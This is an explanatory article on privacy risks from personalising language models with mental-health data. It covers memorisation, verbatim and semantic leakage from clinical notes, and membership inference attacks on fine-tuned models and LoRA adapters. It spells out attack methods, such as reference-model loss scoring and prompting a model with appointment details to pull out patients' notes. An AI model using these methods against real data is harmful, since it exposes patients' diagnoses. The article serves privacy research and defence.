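# Privacy risks of personalising language models with psychological data, and the defences against them

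## Psychological data and the ways they enter a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Personalising it means fitting its output to a particular person or group. In mental health, developers do this with psychological data, which are records of what people feel, think and do, from a psychiatrist's notes to a phone's log of when its owner fell asleep. Developers want these data because few real counselling sessions are on the public web and a general-purpose model starts with no information about its user.

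A model can retain details of the private text it trains on (memorisation). Someone with access to the model may then recover a passage of that text (extraction), or infer from the model's behaviour that a given text was in the training data (membership inference). A model can also help link an unnamed record to the person it describes (re-identification), even if it never trained on that record. Which of these can happen, and to whom, depends on what the data are and how they reach the model.

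### Three kinds of data

Clinical records and therapy transcripts are the most familiar kind of psychological data. An invented therapist's note might read: "Client, 34, teaches at the island's only primary school. Panic attacks since her brother Daniel's arrest in March. Has not told her husband." Software can easily find a name or a birth date in a table, but therapy consists of stories, which Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* can identify people indirectly. Deleting "Daniel" from this note does little to hide the client, since an island with one primary school cannot have many teachers aged 34. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, treats information as personal if it is about someone who is identifiable "directly or indirectly".

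Recordings add a patient's voice and face to the data, and they can reveal personal information even after researchers replace the audio with numerical features. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe a voice's spectrum, can reveal a patient's age and gender, and Mandal and colleagues note that they can also be used to reconstruct speech. Many patients are reluctant to have their sessions recorded, which keeps clinical datasets small.

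Chatbots, by contrast, receive plenty of psychological data from their users. Someone might write, "can't tell anyone this but I started drinking again, Mark thinks I'm at the gym." In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 404 Media). Neither figure directly measures how many people confide in AI, since advice need not be personal. The numbers are lower among US adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social dealings with AI. In its full report, *The Rise of AI Companions*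 (2026), half of that group agreed that they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, which is 13 or 14% of adults online and close to Pew's figure.

Chat logs may also hold things that a clinical file lacks. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that 51% of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, while only 37% said the same of psychologists. In *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*, Anvari and Wehbe (2025) argue that people without clinical guidance tell these systems more than their problem calls for, often with no clear idea of what the operator stores or reuses. This is plausible, but the paper outlines a study of over-disclosure and does not measure its extent.

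Longitudinal behavioural data are repeated measurements of one person over weeks or years, such as sleep, movement, typing rhythm and mood diary entries. A developer can turn them into text ("Week 14: asleep 03:40 to 11:10 most days, 1,900 steps, typing 18% slower than in week 10, mood 3 out of 10") or into features, a row of numbers such as 7.5, 1900, −0.18, 3. *FedMentor* (2025), a paper on training mental-health language models across several data holders, cites two earlier systems built on phone data. FedMood detects mood from mobile health data, and FedTherapist monitors mental health through the language people produce on their smartphones. A month of late nights followed by a week of hardly moving may point to a depressive episode that the phone's owner has never mentioned to anyone.

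### Why a leak is hard to repair

The clearest case of leaked therapy notes, the breach of the Finnish psychotherapy provider Vastaamo, did not involve a language model. According to the Finnish courts, Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into Vastaamo's systems in November 2018, downloaded its patient database and later published the details of about 33,000 people. Victims received demands to pay a ransom or have information about their therapy spread. In July 2026 Finland's Supreme Court refused Kivimäki leave to appeal, which made his sentence of six years and eleven months final (Kaleva, *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu*, 2026).

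The sentence did not recover the records, which included conversations about abuse and suicidal thoughts. Digital Watch's *Finnish data breach exposed thousands of patients* reports that the full database had already circulated on the dark web despite efforts to stop it. Unlike a stolen card number, a patient's history cannot be replaced. Mandal and colleagues write that identifying a patient can lead to workplace discrimination, social isolation and blackmail, among other harms, and any of these may worsen the illness that brought the person to therapy.

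Therapy notes and transcripts also describe many people who never went to therapy. In the invented note, Daniel did not see the therapist or agree to anything, and his sister cannot consent for him.

The Vastaamo breach is evidence of the harm caused by exposing psychological data. How often language models expose such data is a separate question, and the answer depends on how training changes their weights.

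### Next-token probability, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss measures the mismatch as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token.

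$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. A loss near zero means that the model could predict the text almost perfectly. Suppose a model gives "Daniel" a probability of 0.02 after "her brother" in the therapist's note. That token adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. If further training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only about 0.5.

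Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific body of data. The software computes the loss on the new texts and repeatedly changes the weights, the model's adjustable numbers, slightly to lower it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) expresses the goal as maximising the summed log-probability of the training tokens, which is the same goal with the sign reversed. This goal does not distinguish useful patterns, such as how a counsellor answers somebody in a panic, from private details, such as a client's brother being called Daniel, because predicting either one better lowers the loss.

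Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion of them, each customised copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Where the model would multiply an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, it now computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is a small number the developer picks. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. A square matrix with GPT-3's side length of 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, the matching $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. By adapting only some of the matrices with $r = 4$, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

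Such a file, called an adapter, takes few enough resources to make that every user can have one. It is small compared with the model but not with a patient's file, since the transcript of a fifty-minute session is perhaps 50 kilobytes. File size is only a loose guide to how much text weights retain, but an adapter's small size alone is no reason to think it cannot retain a name.

### Four uses, and where the private information sits

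A clinic or company can fine-tune one shared model on many people's records. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with counselling dialogues, adding safeguards during training, and the online-therapy company Talkspace has used its patients' messages to train models. The private information is then stored in weights that serve every user. Whatever the model retains from one client's sessions is mixed with everyone else's information in those weights, so the operator cannot simply find and delete it.

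Training a separate adapter for each person keeps what is learned from one person's data separate from what is learned from everyone else's. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes the standard method, which is to freeze the model's weights and, for a user $u$ with history $H_u$, train an addition to them that minimises the loss on $H_u$ alone.

$$\Delta W_u^{*} = \arg\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathcal{L}(W + \Delta W;\ H_u)$$

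The private information sits in a file that belongs to one user, which the operator can encrypt, keep on her own device or erase.

Much of such a file may not be specific to her. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared adapters trained separately on different users. They found that 32 directions taken from one group of users, 0.8% of the dimensions available, captured between 54% and 68% of the "energy" (the squared size) of the adapters of people outside the group. Random directions captured 0.78%. Their own design therefore puts most of the adaptation into shared components and fits only eight numbers to each new user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters they tested it against.

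Eight numbers can hardly contain a sentence. But the shared components are trained on other people's histories, and the system also uses the new user's history to select among those components. Much of the private information has therefore moved elsewhere. Sui and colleagues tested accuracy on a general personalisation benchmark, and their results don't show how much any of these parts leaks.

A memory store personalises a model without changing its weights. The system saves notes or past conversations ("partner is Mark; drinking again since May"), searches them when a new message arrives and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. The private information is readable text in a database and, during a conversation, in the prompt, where an attacker may try to make the model repeat it. Deleting a note removes it, except from any backups and logs.

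A classifier trained to detect distress returns a label or a score, such as 0.87 for acute distress, instead of text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* observes that earlier attempts to train mental-health models without pooling the data mostly produced classifiers, such as ones that detect depression from multilingual text. A classifier's weights can hold traces of the training records, just as a shared chatbot's can, although an outsider can learn far less from a single number than from text. The score is itself new health information about whoever wrote the message, and it is stored wherever the operator logs it. The fact that someone's text was used in training can also be sensitive. If every training text came from patients of one clinic, proving that a woman's text was among them also proves that she was a patient.

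A single product can combine several of these methods. A companion app might run a fine-tuned shared model, use a memory store and pass each message through a classifier, so a user's confession about drinking can end up in all three.

### What an adversary can see

In privacy research, an "adversary" is anyone who might learn something they should not, such as a criminal, a curious employee or a suspicious husband. Adversaries differ mainly in which part of the system they can observe.

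| What the adversary sees | Who might be in that position | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Any user of the chatbot | Putting questions and reading the replies |
| Probabilities | A customer whose programming interface returns them | Computing the loss on a text of the adversary's choice |
| Weights | Anyone who downloads or steals the model or adapter; the operator's staff | Unlimited private queries, exact probabilities, inspection of the model's internals |
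| Training updates | The server in federated learning, or someone who intercepts the traffic | Examining how one participant's data changed the model |

An adversary can learn more from a model's token probabilities than from its text replies, which show only the tokens it chose. With the probabilities, he can take a sentence he suspects was in the training data and check whether its loss is unusually low. If he has the weights, he can repeat this check as often as he likes without anyone noticing, which is one reason Mandal and colleagues hold that developers cannot release weights trained on patients' data.

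In federated learning, data stay with their holders, such as hospitals or phones, which send only training updates (changes to the model) to a central server. Until the server averages an update with others, it may reflect a few conversations from one person.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports, drawing on earlier experiments, that models can reproduce sensitive training text even when no one is attacking them. The operator of a service often doesn't need an attack to obtain sensitive data, because it holds the raw conversations.

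The privacy risk also depends on what the adversary already knows. A headmaster may be able to identify one of his staff from a single line about a teacher with panic attacks, while a stranger would learn almost nothing from it.

### One record or one person

Every defence needs a defined unit of protection. Record-level protection covers one text, such as a session, a message or a day of sensor readings. Person-level protection covers everything one person contributed.

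Suppose the teacher attends 40 sessions and talks about her brother's arrest in 30 of them. If the developer removes any one transcript, the model still trains on at least 29 that mention the arrest. A guarantee that no single session has much influence on the model can therefore hold exactly and still give her little protection on the arrest, the one point she cares about. If the developer counts each message, rather than each session, as a record, the guarantee covers only a sentence or two at a time.

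Person-level protection is harder to provide because the method has to mask a much larger contribution. The developer must also know which records belong to the same person, which can be difficult if names have been removed to protect privacy.

Even person-level protection leaves Daniel out, because it covers the people who contributed data and he contributed none. If his sister, his mother and his former partner all see therapists at the same clinic, the arrest enters the training data through all three of their files, and protecting each of them separately is not enough to protect him.

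## How trained models memorise and reproduce private text

Learning general patterns and learning private details both lower a model's loss, so a low loss on a therapist's note is not enough to tell which the model has learned.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by splitting a dataset into random halves, training one model on each half with the same settings, and comparing the probabilities that the models give to the same token.

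$$\mathrm{TRA}_t = \log p_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ comes from the model that trained on the text and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the model that trained on the other half. Suppose the first model gives "Daniel" a probability of 0.6 after "her brother" and the second gives it 0.02. The difference in log probability is ln 30, or about 3.4. For a phrase like "panic attacks", which appears in both halves, the two probabilities would be similar and the difference close to zero.

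### Why training stores rare details

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues infer from their results that a model first learns what its training examples have in common and then, if training continues, what is specific to each. In one experiment, the model had to produce a job applicant's "portal number", which a hidden rule computed from details in the applicant's file. The model learned an easy rule within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and memorised almost nothing. If the rule was too hard to learn, the model could lower its loss only by linking each number to the applicant's name and ID.

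They also mixed in a few examples that asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the file. Memorisation was stronger when such examples were rare in an otherwise easy dataset. A brother's name in a therapy note is much like the favourite number, because a model could not work out "Daniel" from general knowledge of therapy.

Some memorisation may be unavoidable in a well-trained model. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models at the epoch where they had learned best. In a language whose strings were hard to predict, nearly all the training strings counted as memorised under two measures, but none did under a third, which used a fixed threshold. Claims about how much a model has memorised therefore depend heavily on the measure used.

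*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that models can memorise names and other identifiers that appear only in the input. Training a model to output only harmless things, such as a diagnosis code, therefore does not necessarily prevent it from memorising private information.

### Repetition, training time and model size

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition on extractable text as the most widely corroborated result in the field. One experiment cited in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) found that models generated about ten times as much memorised text when developers had not removed duplicates from the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues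 found that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of times the text is repeated, and of the length of the prompt.

Clinicians often start a note by copying the previous one and editing it, and these edited copies also strengthen memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token passages in training data along with altered copies of them. An altered copy with ten tokens replaced had 60 to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, and one with fifty replaced still had 13 to 19%. If those rates hold for clinical notes, a paragraph of history that a therapist pastes into 40 notes, changing a tenth of it each time, would have about the effect of 25 exact copies. Software that removes only exact duplicates would leave all 40.

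Shilov and colleagues also found that the effect comes mostly from shared wording and very little from shared meaning. A model should therefore be less likely to memorise any one passage if a client retells her brother's arrest in new words at 30 sessions than if a therapist pastes the same summary 30 times. The new wording does little to protect names, which stay the same in every retelling.

Every extra epoch also repeats the whole dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on worked reasoning examples. After 16 epochs, the models predicted the tokens of their training examples almost perfectly, whether they had 200 examples or 3,200. Their scores on reasoning tests kept improving until the models had almost fully memorised the examples. Developers in mental health, where small datasets are normal, may therefore have a good reason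 to train for many epochs.

The usual safeguard is early stopping, which means ending training when the loss on unseen text (the validation loss) stops falling. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation kept rising until training had run about ten times that long, so stopping early prevented much of it. Early stopping helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details. Validation loss is an average over all tokens, so a few names hardly affect it.

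Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found the same weakness when they fine-tuned a medical model on 10,000 hospital records. Memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, but validation loss kept falling until the seventh, when the model's diagnoses were also most accurate. At the seventh epoch, the model copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from 7.53% of the training records. By the tenth, this had risen to 11.61%.

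*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that memorisation rises nearly log-linearly with model size, but at rates that differ a lot between model families. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models need fewer presentations of a text to memorise it, and that large ones can memorise it after seeing it once. A detail can therefore be at risk even if it occurs only once in the training data.

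Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, however, found no consistent effect of model size when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. The increase with size in other studies may also come partly from larger models being better at predicting text they have not memorised. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), larger models reproduce more training text, but a smaller proportion of it counts as memorised after the metric accounts for what a model could have produced without memorising it. A clinic that chooses a small model to protect privacy may therefore gain less than it expects.

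Adapters seem to memorise less than some other forms of fine-tuning. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on GPT-2. Training only the final layer leaked the most by a wide margin, and small adapters were among the methods that leaked least. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA, a type of adapter, also reduces memorisation in later models. In one of its tests, fewer than five generated samples came close to the training text. But the 7.53% above, from Li and colleagues, also came from a model trained with LoRA.

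### Extractable text and semantic leakage

The standard definition of extraction comes from Carlini and colleagues, and *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies it to electronic health records (EHRs). Suppose the training data contain a passage $p$ of $k$ tokens, followed directly by a string $s$. Then $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model, prompted with $p$, outputs exactly $s$ when it always picks the most probable next token. In a patient's record, $p$ could be the first half of a note, and $s$ could be the second half or just the diagnosis that comes next.

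This definition includes some text that a model did not memorise. For example, a model can correctly complete "the capital of France is" without having memorised any particular document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* reports that up to 90% of the extractable four-token names it tested did not count as memorised under its stricter measure. The proportion should be lower for private people, because a model can hardly work out their names from other text.

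The definition also misses leaks that involve no copying. A model might output "has been anxious since a close relative went to prison" about the teacher with the arrested brother. Hardly any of those words are in her therapist's note, but the output reveals what she told him. This is semantic leakage, which conveys a private fact in other words, whereas verbatim leakage reproduces the original wording.

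Semantic leakage is harder to measure because someone has to judge what each output means. The measurement also needs a comparison with people outside the training data, because a model that describes a patient on antidepressants as depressed may only be making a sensible guess.

### Leakage from family doctors' notes

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured both kinds of leakage in one model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, for three epochs on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States, an average of 14 notes per patient. The notes kept the patients' names and other identifiers.

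The researchers then prompted the model with facts about a patient and let it generate a clinical note. They varied how much an attacker would have to know:

- public facts, namely age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children;
- the same facts plus the patient's name;
- those plus a partial list of medicines;
- appointment details, namely name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, the provider's name and the practice's location;
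- appointment details plus the main complaint from the latest note;
- all of that plus the note's history of the present illness.

An attacker could get public facts from social media or an acquaintance. A billing clerk, or a husband who opens an appointment reminder, might see the appointment details. An attacker would have the last two sets only if they already had part of a leaked note.

To measure verbatim leakage, Ronaghi and colleagues counted a token as memorised if it fell within a run of at least 30 tokens that also occurred in the patient's own training notes. Memorised tokens made up 4.8% of the average generated note when the model was given only public facts, and 85.6% when it was given the most information. Adding the appointment details produced the largest increase. Given only those details, the model copied at least one passage in 95.9% of its generations. These generations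 drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so details of one appointment could bring out text from several visits.

Adding appointment details also changed the form of the prompt. The notes in the training data open with these details, so a prompt made of them looks more like the start of a real note than a list of public facts does. Some of the increase may come from this resemblance rather than the extra information. If so, the low figure for public facts could understate what a more careful attacker would get from them.

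Much of the copied text was harmless. When the prompt was appointment details, 36% of memorised tokens were template text, such as section headings or "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". The proportion was about 87.5% in the checklist of symptoms by body system. Of the memorised passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The 95.9% figure therefore does not mean that the model revealed private information about nearly every patient.

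Other copied passages revealed something about one particular patient, especially passages from the history of the present illness. Of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copying notes forward probably increases memorisation. This fits what Shilov and colleagues found, but proving it here would require comparing the reproduced passages with ones the model did not reproduce.

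#### Which diagnoses leaked

To measure semantic leakage, the researchers tested whether the generated notes revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. They excluded prompts that gave the diagnosis away and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judge each note. Human reviewers found that GPT-5 too often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. A reviewer therefore rechecked every positive verdict based only on symptoms and reversed 82% of those about generated notes.

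The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random patient who has the diagnosis above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The calculation is the same as for an attack AUC, but compares people with and without a diagnosis instead of people inside and outside the training data. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of positive statements that are correct. If generated notes attribute HIV to ten patients and nine of them have it, the PPV is 0.9.

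With appointment details as the prompt, Ronaghi and colleagues obtained these results for patients in the training data:

| Diagnosis | AUROC (95% interval) | PPV | Generated notes counted, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.98 | 76 |
| HIV | 0.82 (0.70–0.93) | 1.00 | 62 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) | 1.00 | 107 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.68 (0.56–0.80) | 0.75 | 79 |
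| Anxiety | 0.67 (0.57–0.77) | 0.76 | 116 |
| Depression | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) | 0.67 | 152 |

The psychiatric diagnoses leaked less than abortion and HIV, whose figures are given in the paper's abstract, and the result for depression is indistinguishable from guessing. One possible reason is that the practices' standard checklist includes a line recording that a patient is "negative for" anxiety, depression and other psychiatric symptoms. A model that has memorised this line may reproduce it for people who are depressed.

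The AUROC covers only generations that mention the diagnosis, and the last column shows how many did. For abortion, this was 76 out of 200 generated notes, so the score of 0.91 does not mean that an attacker could learn the truth about 91% of patients.

A PPV of 1.00 also might not hold for patients in general, because the researchers chose test groups in which about half the patients had the diagnosis. In the bipolar test, the model correctly attributed the disorder to roughly a third of the 97 patients who had it and to none of the 103 who did not. With no errors in 103 patients, the true error rate could still be 2%. At that rate, among 1,000 patients from the training data, where only 4.3% had bipolar disorder, the model would name the disorder correctly for about 15 and wrongly for about 19. A positive result is therefore more reliable for an attacker who already has reason to suspect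 the diagnosis than for one who searches through all patients.

#### How much came from training

The model might have inferred some diagnoses from age, sex or medicines. To check this, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on patients whose notes were not in the training data. They matched the two groups on age, sex and number of notes. The difference between the two groups' AUROCs is the part of the score that comes from training on the patients' notes. Averaged over the six diagnoses, the difference was 0.000 for public facts, 0.020 with a name and 0.024 with medicines.

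With appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.739 for patients in the training data, 0.223 higher than for patients outside it. Patients outside the training data therefore averaged about 0.52, which is close to guessing, so nearly all of the leakage at this level came from a patient's notes being in the training data. The gaps were largest for HIV (0.32) and abortion (0.29), which leaves an average of about 0.18 for the four psychiatric diagnoses. The HIV figure is less reliable than the others because HIV patients inside and outside the training data were poorly matched, differing in sex by 0.43 standard deviations.

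Several choices probably made the leakage larger than it would be in a real product. The researchers did not de-identify the notes, so the model could learn to connect a name and birth date with a medical history. They included only patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, to study the people a leak would hurt most. They also reported results after the third epoch, although validation loss was lowest after the first (0.409, against 0.447 after the third). Going by the experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, a model from the first epoch would probably have memorised less.

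The model also had no post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Ronaghi and colleagues note that post-training might suppress the copying of notes but might also make a model more responsive to requests for private information.

### Results from hospital records

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the medical model and Llama-3-Instruct-8B on the 10,000 hospital records. They then prompted the models with the opening of each record and compared the output with the rest of the record. Llama reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens in 2.29% of cases when the prompt was 50 tokens long, and in 28.17% when it was 500. But before fine-tuning, it had already done so in 7.24% of cases with the 500-token prompts, presumably because clinical text contains many stock phrases. The difference of about 21 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect of fine-tuning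 than the full 28.17%.

The fine-tuned Llama's 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifiers that US health privacy law covers. These included 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The model may not have memorised all of them, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the count for patients outside the training data, and a model may be able to infer some ages from the prompt. Ronaghi and colleagues used matched groups, so their results are stronger evidence that training itself caused the leak.

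The identifier count left out details that may matter more for therapy. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details outside the usual legal categories. These included 19 histories of substance or alcohol use and 34 references to family members, two of which concerned family trauma. People like Daniel can therefore appear in a model's output even if they were never patients.

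The paper also reports that up to 87% of memorised content survives later fine-tuning. That figure is for Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the memorised text came from public clinical guidelines rather than patients' notes. With shorter prompts, the overlap was between 62% and 72%. The result still suggests that developers cannot rely on later training with other data to remove private text from a model.

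Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 hospital patients, written as sequences of codes for diagnoses, medicines and other events. They then prompted it with the shortest opening of a record that matched only one patient in the training data. Among people with depression, being in the training data made no detectable difference to how often the model generated the depression code, which appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients it had never trained on.

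Stibbe and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. This model recovered the labels only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.549. When they deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, the AUROC was 1.000. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation, and the large model showed little of it. Many clinics that might fine-tune a model have closer to 1,000 patients than 228,508.

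Ronaghi and colleagues also found weak leakage for depression, so the two teams' results there do not really conflict. For the other diagnoses, the results probably differ partly because the data did. The coded records had no names, doctors or free text, so the prompts contained nothing like a name and birth date that the model could link to a history. Stibbe and colleagues' model was also about 180 times smaller, with 49.5 million weights. They also note that their prompts were short and that the depression code often came late in a record, perhaps beyond the part the model generated.

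None of these teams trained on therapy transcripts. Transcripts contain names and long personal stories, so they are closer to the family doctors' notes than to the coded records. However, models should memorise less of them verbatim than of the doctors' notes, because nobody pastes last week's conversation into this week's. A therapist's own notes about the same sessions may well contain text copied from earlier notes.

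## Membership inference attacks on fine-tuned models

Membership inference can show that a model was trained on a given text. This can reveal a patient's diagnosis even if the model reproduces nothing from their file. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model fine-tuned only on data from people with a rare disease.

A membership inference attack can reveal that someone has been diagnosed with depression. Suppose a teacher leaves a printed copy of her message to a support app in the school printer, and the headmaster finds it. The message says that she has slept badly since March, but doesn't mention depression or treatment. If the app's developer trained a model only on messages from users diagnosed with depression, and the headmaster can show that hers was among them, he learns her diagnosis. If the developer trained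 the model on messages from all users, he learns only that hers was used.

### Scoring a text

In the simplest attack, the attacker gives each candidate text $x$ the score $-\mathcal{L}(x; M)$, the negative of the model's loss on $x$, and treats a high score as a sign of membership. An attacker who has the model's token probabilities can compute this loss.

A text may have a low loss only because it is easy to predict. The attacker can correct for this with a reference model that was not trained on the text, much as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did for single tokens.

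$$S(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; M_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathcal{L}(x; M)$$

Suppose the teacher's message has a loss of 3.1 in the reference model and 2.4 in the fine-tuned one. Its score is the difference, 0.7. A stock sentence with losses of 1.4 and 1.3 scores only 0.1. An attack that used only the fine-tuned model's loss would have rated the stock sentence as the more likely member, because its loss is lower.

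Finally, the attacker picks a threshold $\tau$ and declares every text with $S(x) > \tau$ a member.

### Error rates and base rates

The true positive rate is the proportion of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The attack AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, and it summarises performance across all thresholds.

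An attacker who wants to be confident that a record was in the training data will use only strict thresholds. An attack's average performance over all thresholds shows little about how well it works at strict ones, so researchers also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, often 1%. At a 1% false positive rate, random guessing identifies 1% of members.

These numbers don't give the attack's positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged person is a member. That probability also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the proportion of candidates who are members.

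$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The probability that a flagged person is a member depends on the share of candidates who are members. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are members, an attack with a true positive rate of 19% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 95 members and 25 non-members, so a flagged person has a 79% probability of being a member. If only 10 are members, the same attack flags about 2 members and about 50 non-members, and the probability drops to about 4%. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) warn in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that even an attack with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when members are rare.

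The headmaster has an easier task than someone searching a whole town, because he has a single candidate and a page addressed to the app. A false alarm can also do harm, since he may act on it without knowing it is false.

### Why fine-tuned models leak more than pretrained ones

Membership inference works poorly on pretraining data, which is usually a huge amount of web text that the model sees about once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to test one of the strongest known attacks. The attack compares the target model with many reference models, only some of which were trained on the candidate text. With 128 reference models, far more than most attackers could afford to train, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the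 usual way.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members closely for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best of their 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. Looser tests can give much higher figures because an attack can succeed without detecting membership, for example by recognising the date when the members are old web pages and the non-members are new ones. On some benchmarks, methods that never query the model have beaten published attacks (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *CheckMIABench*).

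Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often train on them for several passes. Hayes and colleagues isolated part of the effect this has on membership inference, using a model with 44 million weights. The attack's AUC was 0.620 after one pass over a full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which is the same amount of training.

The attacker also often has a better reference, because many developers start from a public model. He can download the version from before fine-tuning and measure what fine-tuning changed. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The mean AUCs were 0.902 and 0.942 with the earlier version as a reference, compared with 0.609 and 0.638 without it.

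Later training does not always leak more. In OLMo-Detect, a simple attack that adjusts the loss for how well a text compresses scored 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.67 on post-training data, but Shi and colleagues attribute such differences to the type of data. Curated maths problems, for example, were far easier to detect than other texts.

### Attacks on adapters and on full fine-tuning

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether adapters are safe from membership inference, as some earlier work had suggested. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a model with seven billion weights, with LoRA on 8,000 medical exam questions. They ran fifteen attacks on 512 of those questions and 512 that were not used in the fine-tuning. After three epochs, the best attack had an AUC of 0.775. It takes the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, adjusts each probability for the spread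 of probabilities at that position, and compares the result with the original Llama-2's. Without this comparison, its AUC was 0.689.

Three epochs was a cautious choice to avoid overfitting. By ten epochs, the best AUC was close to 1. The attacker in these tests had the model's weights, and the tests used exam questions rather than patients' records, so the AUC of 0.775 is only a rough guide to what a clinic should expect.

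Ran and colleagues found that two defences helped. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, lowered the attacks' best AUC by as much as 0.154 at a rate of 95%, with little loss of performance. The other defence was to choose which layers to adapt. On a dataset of news articles, adapting a single type of layer cut the AUC from 0.765 to 0.585, and the model predicted new text almost as well as before. These results cover only the fifteen attacks in the study, and researchers have since published stronger ones.

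#### Error positions

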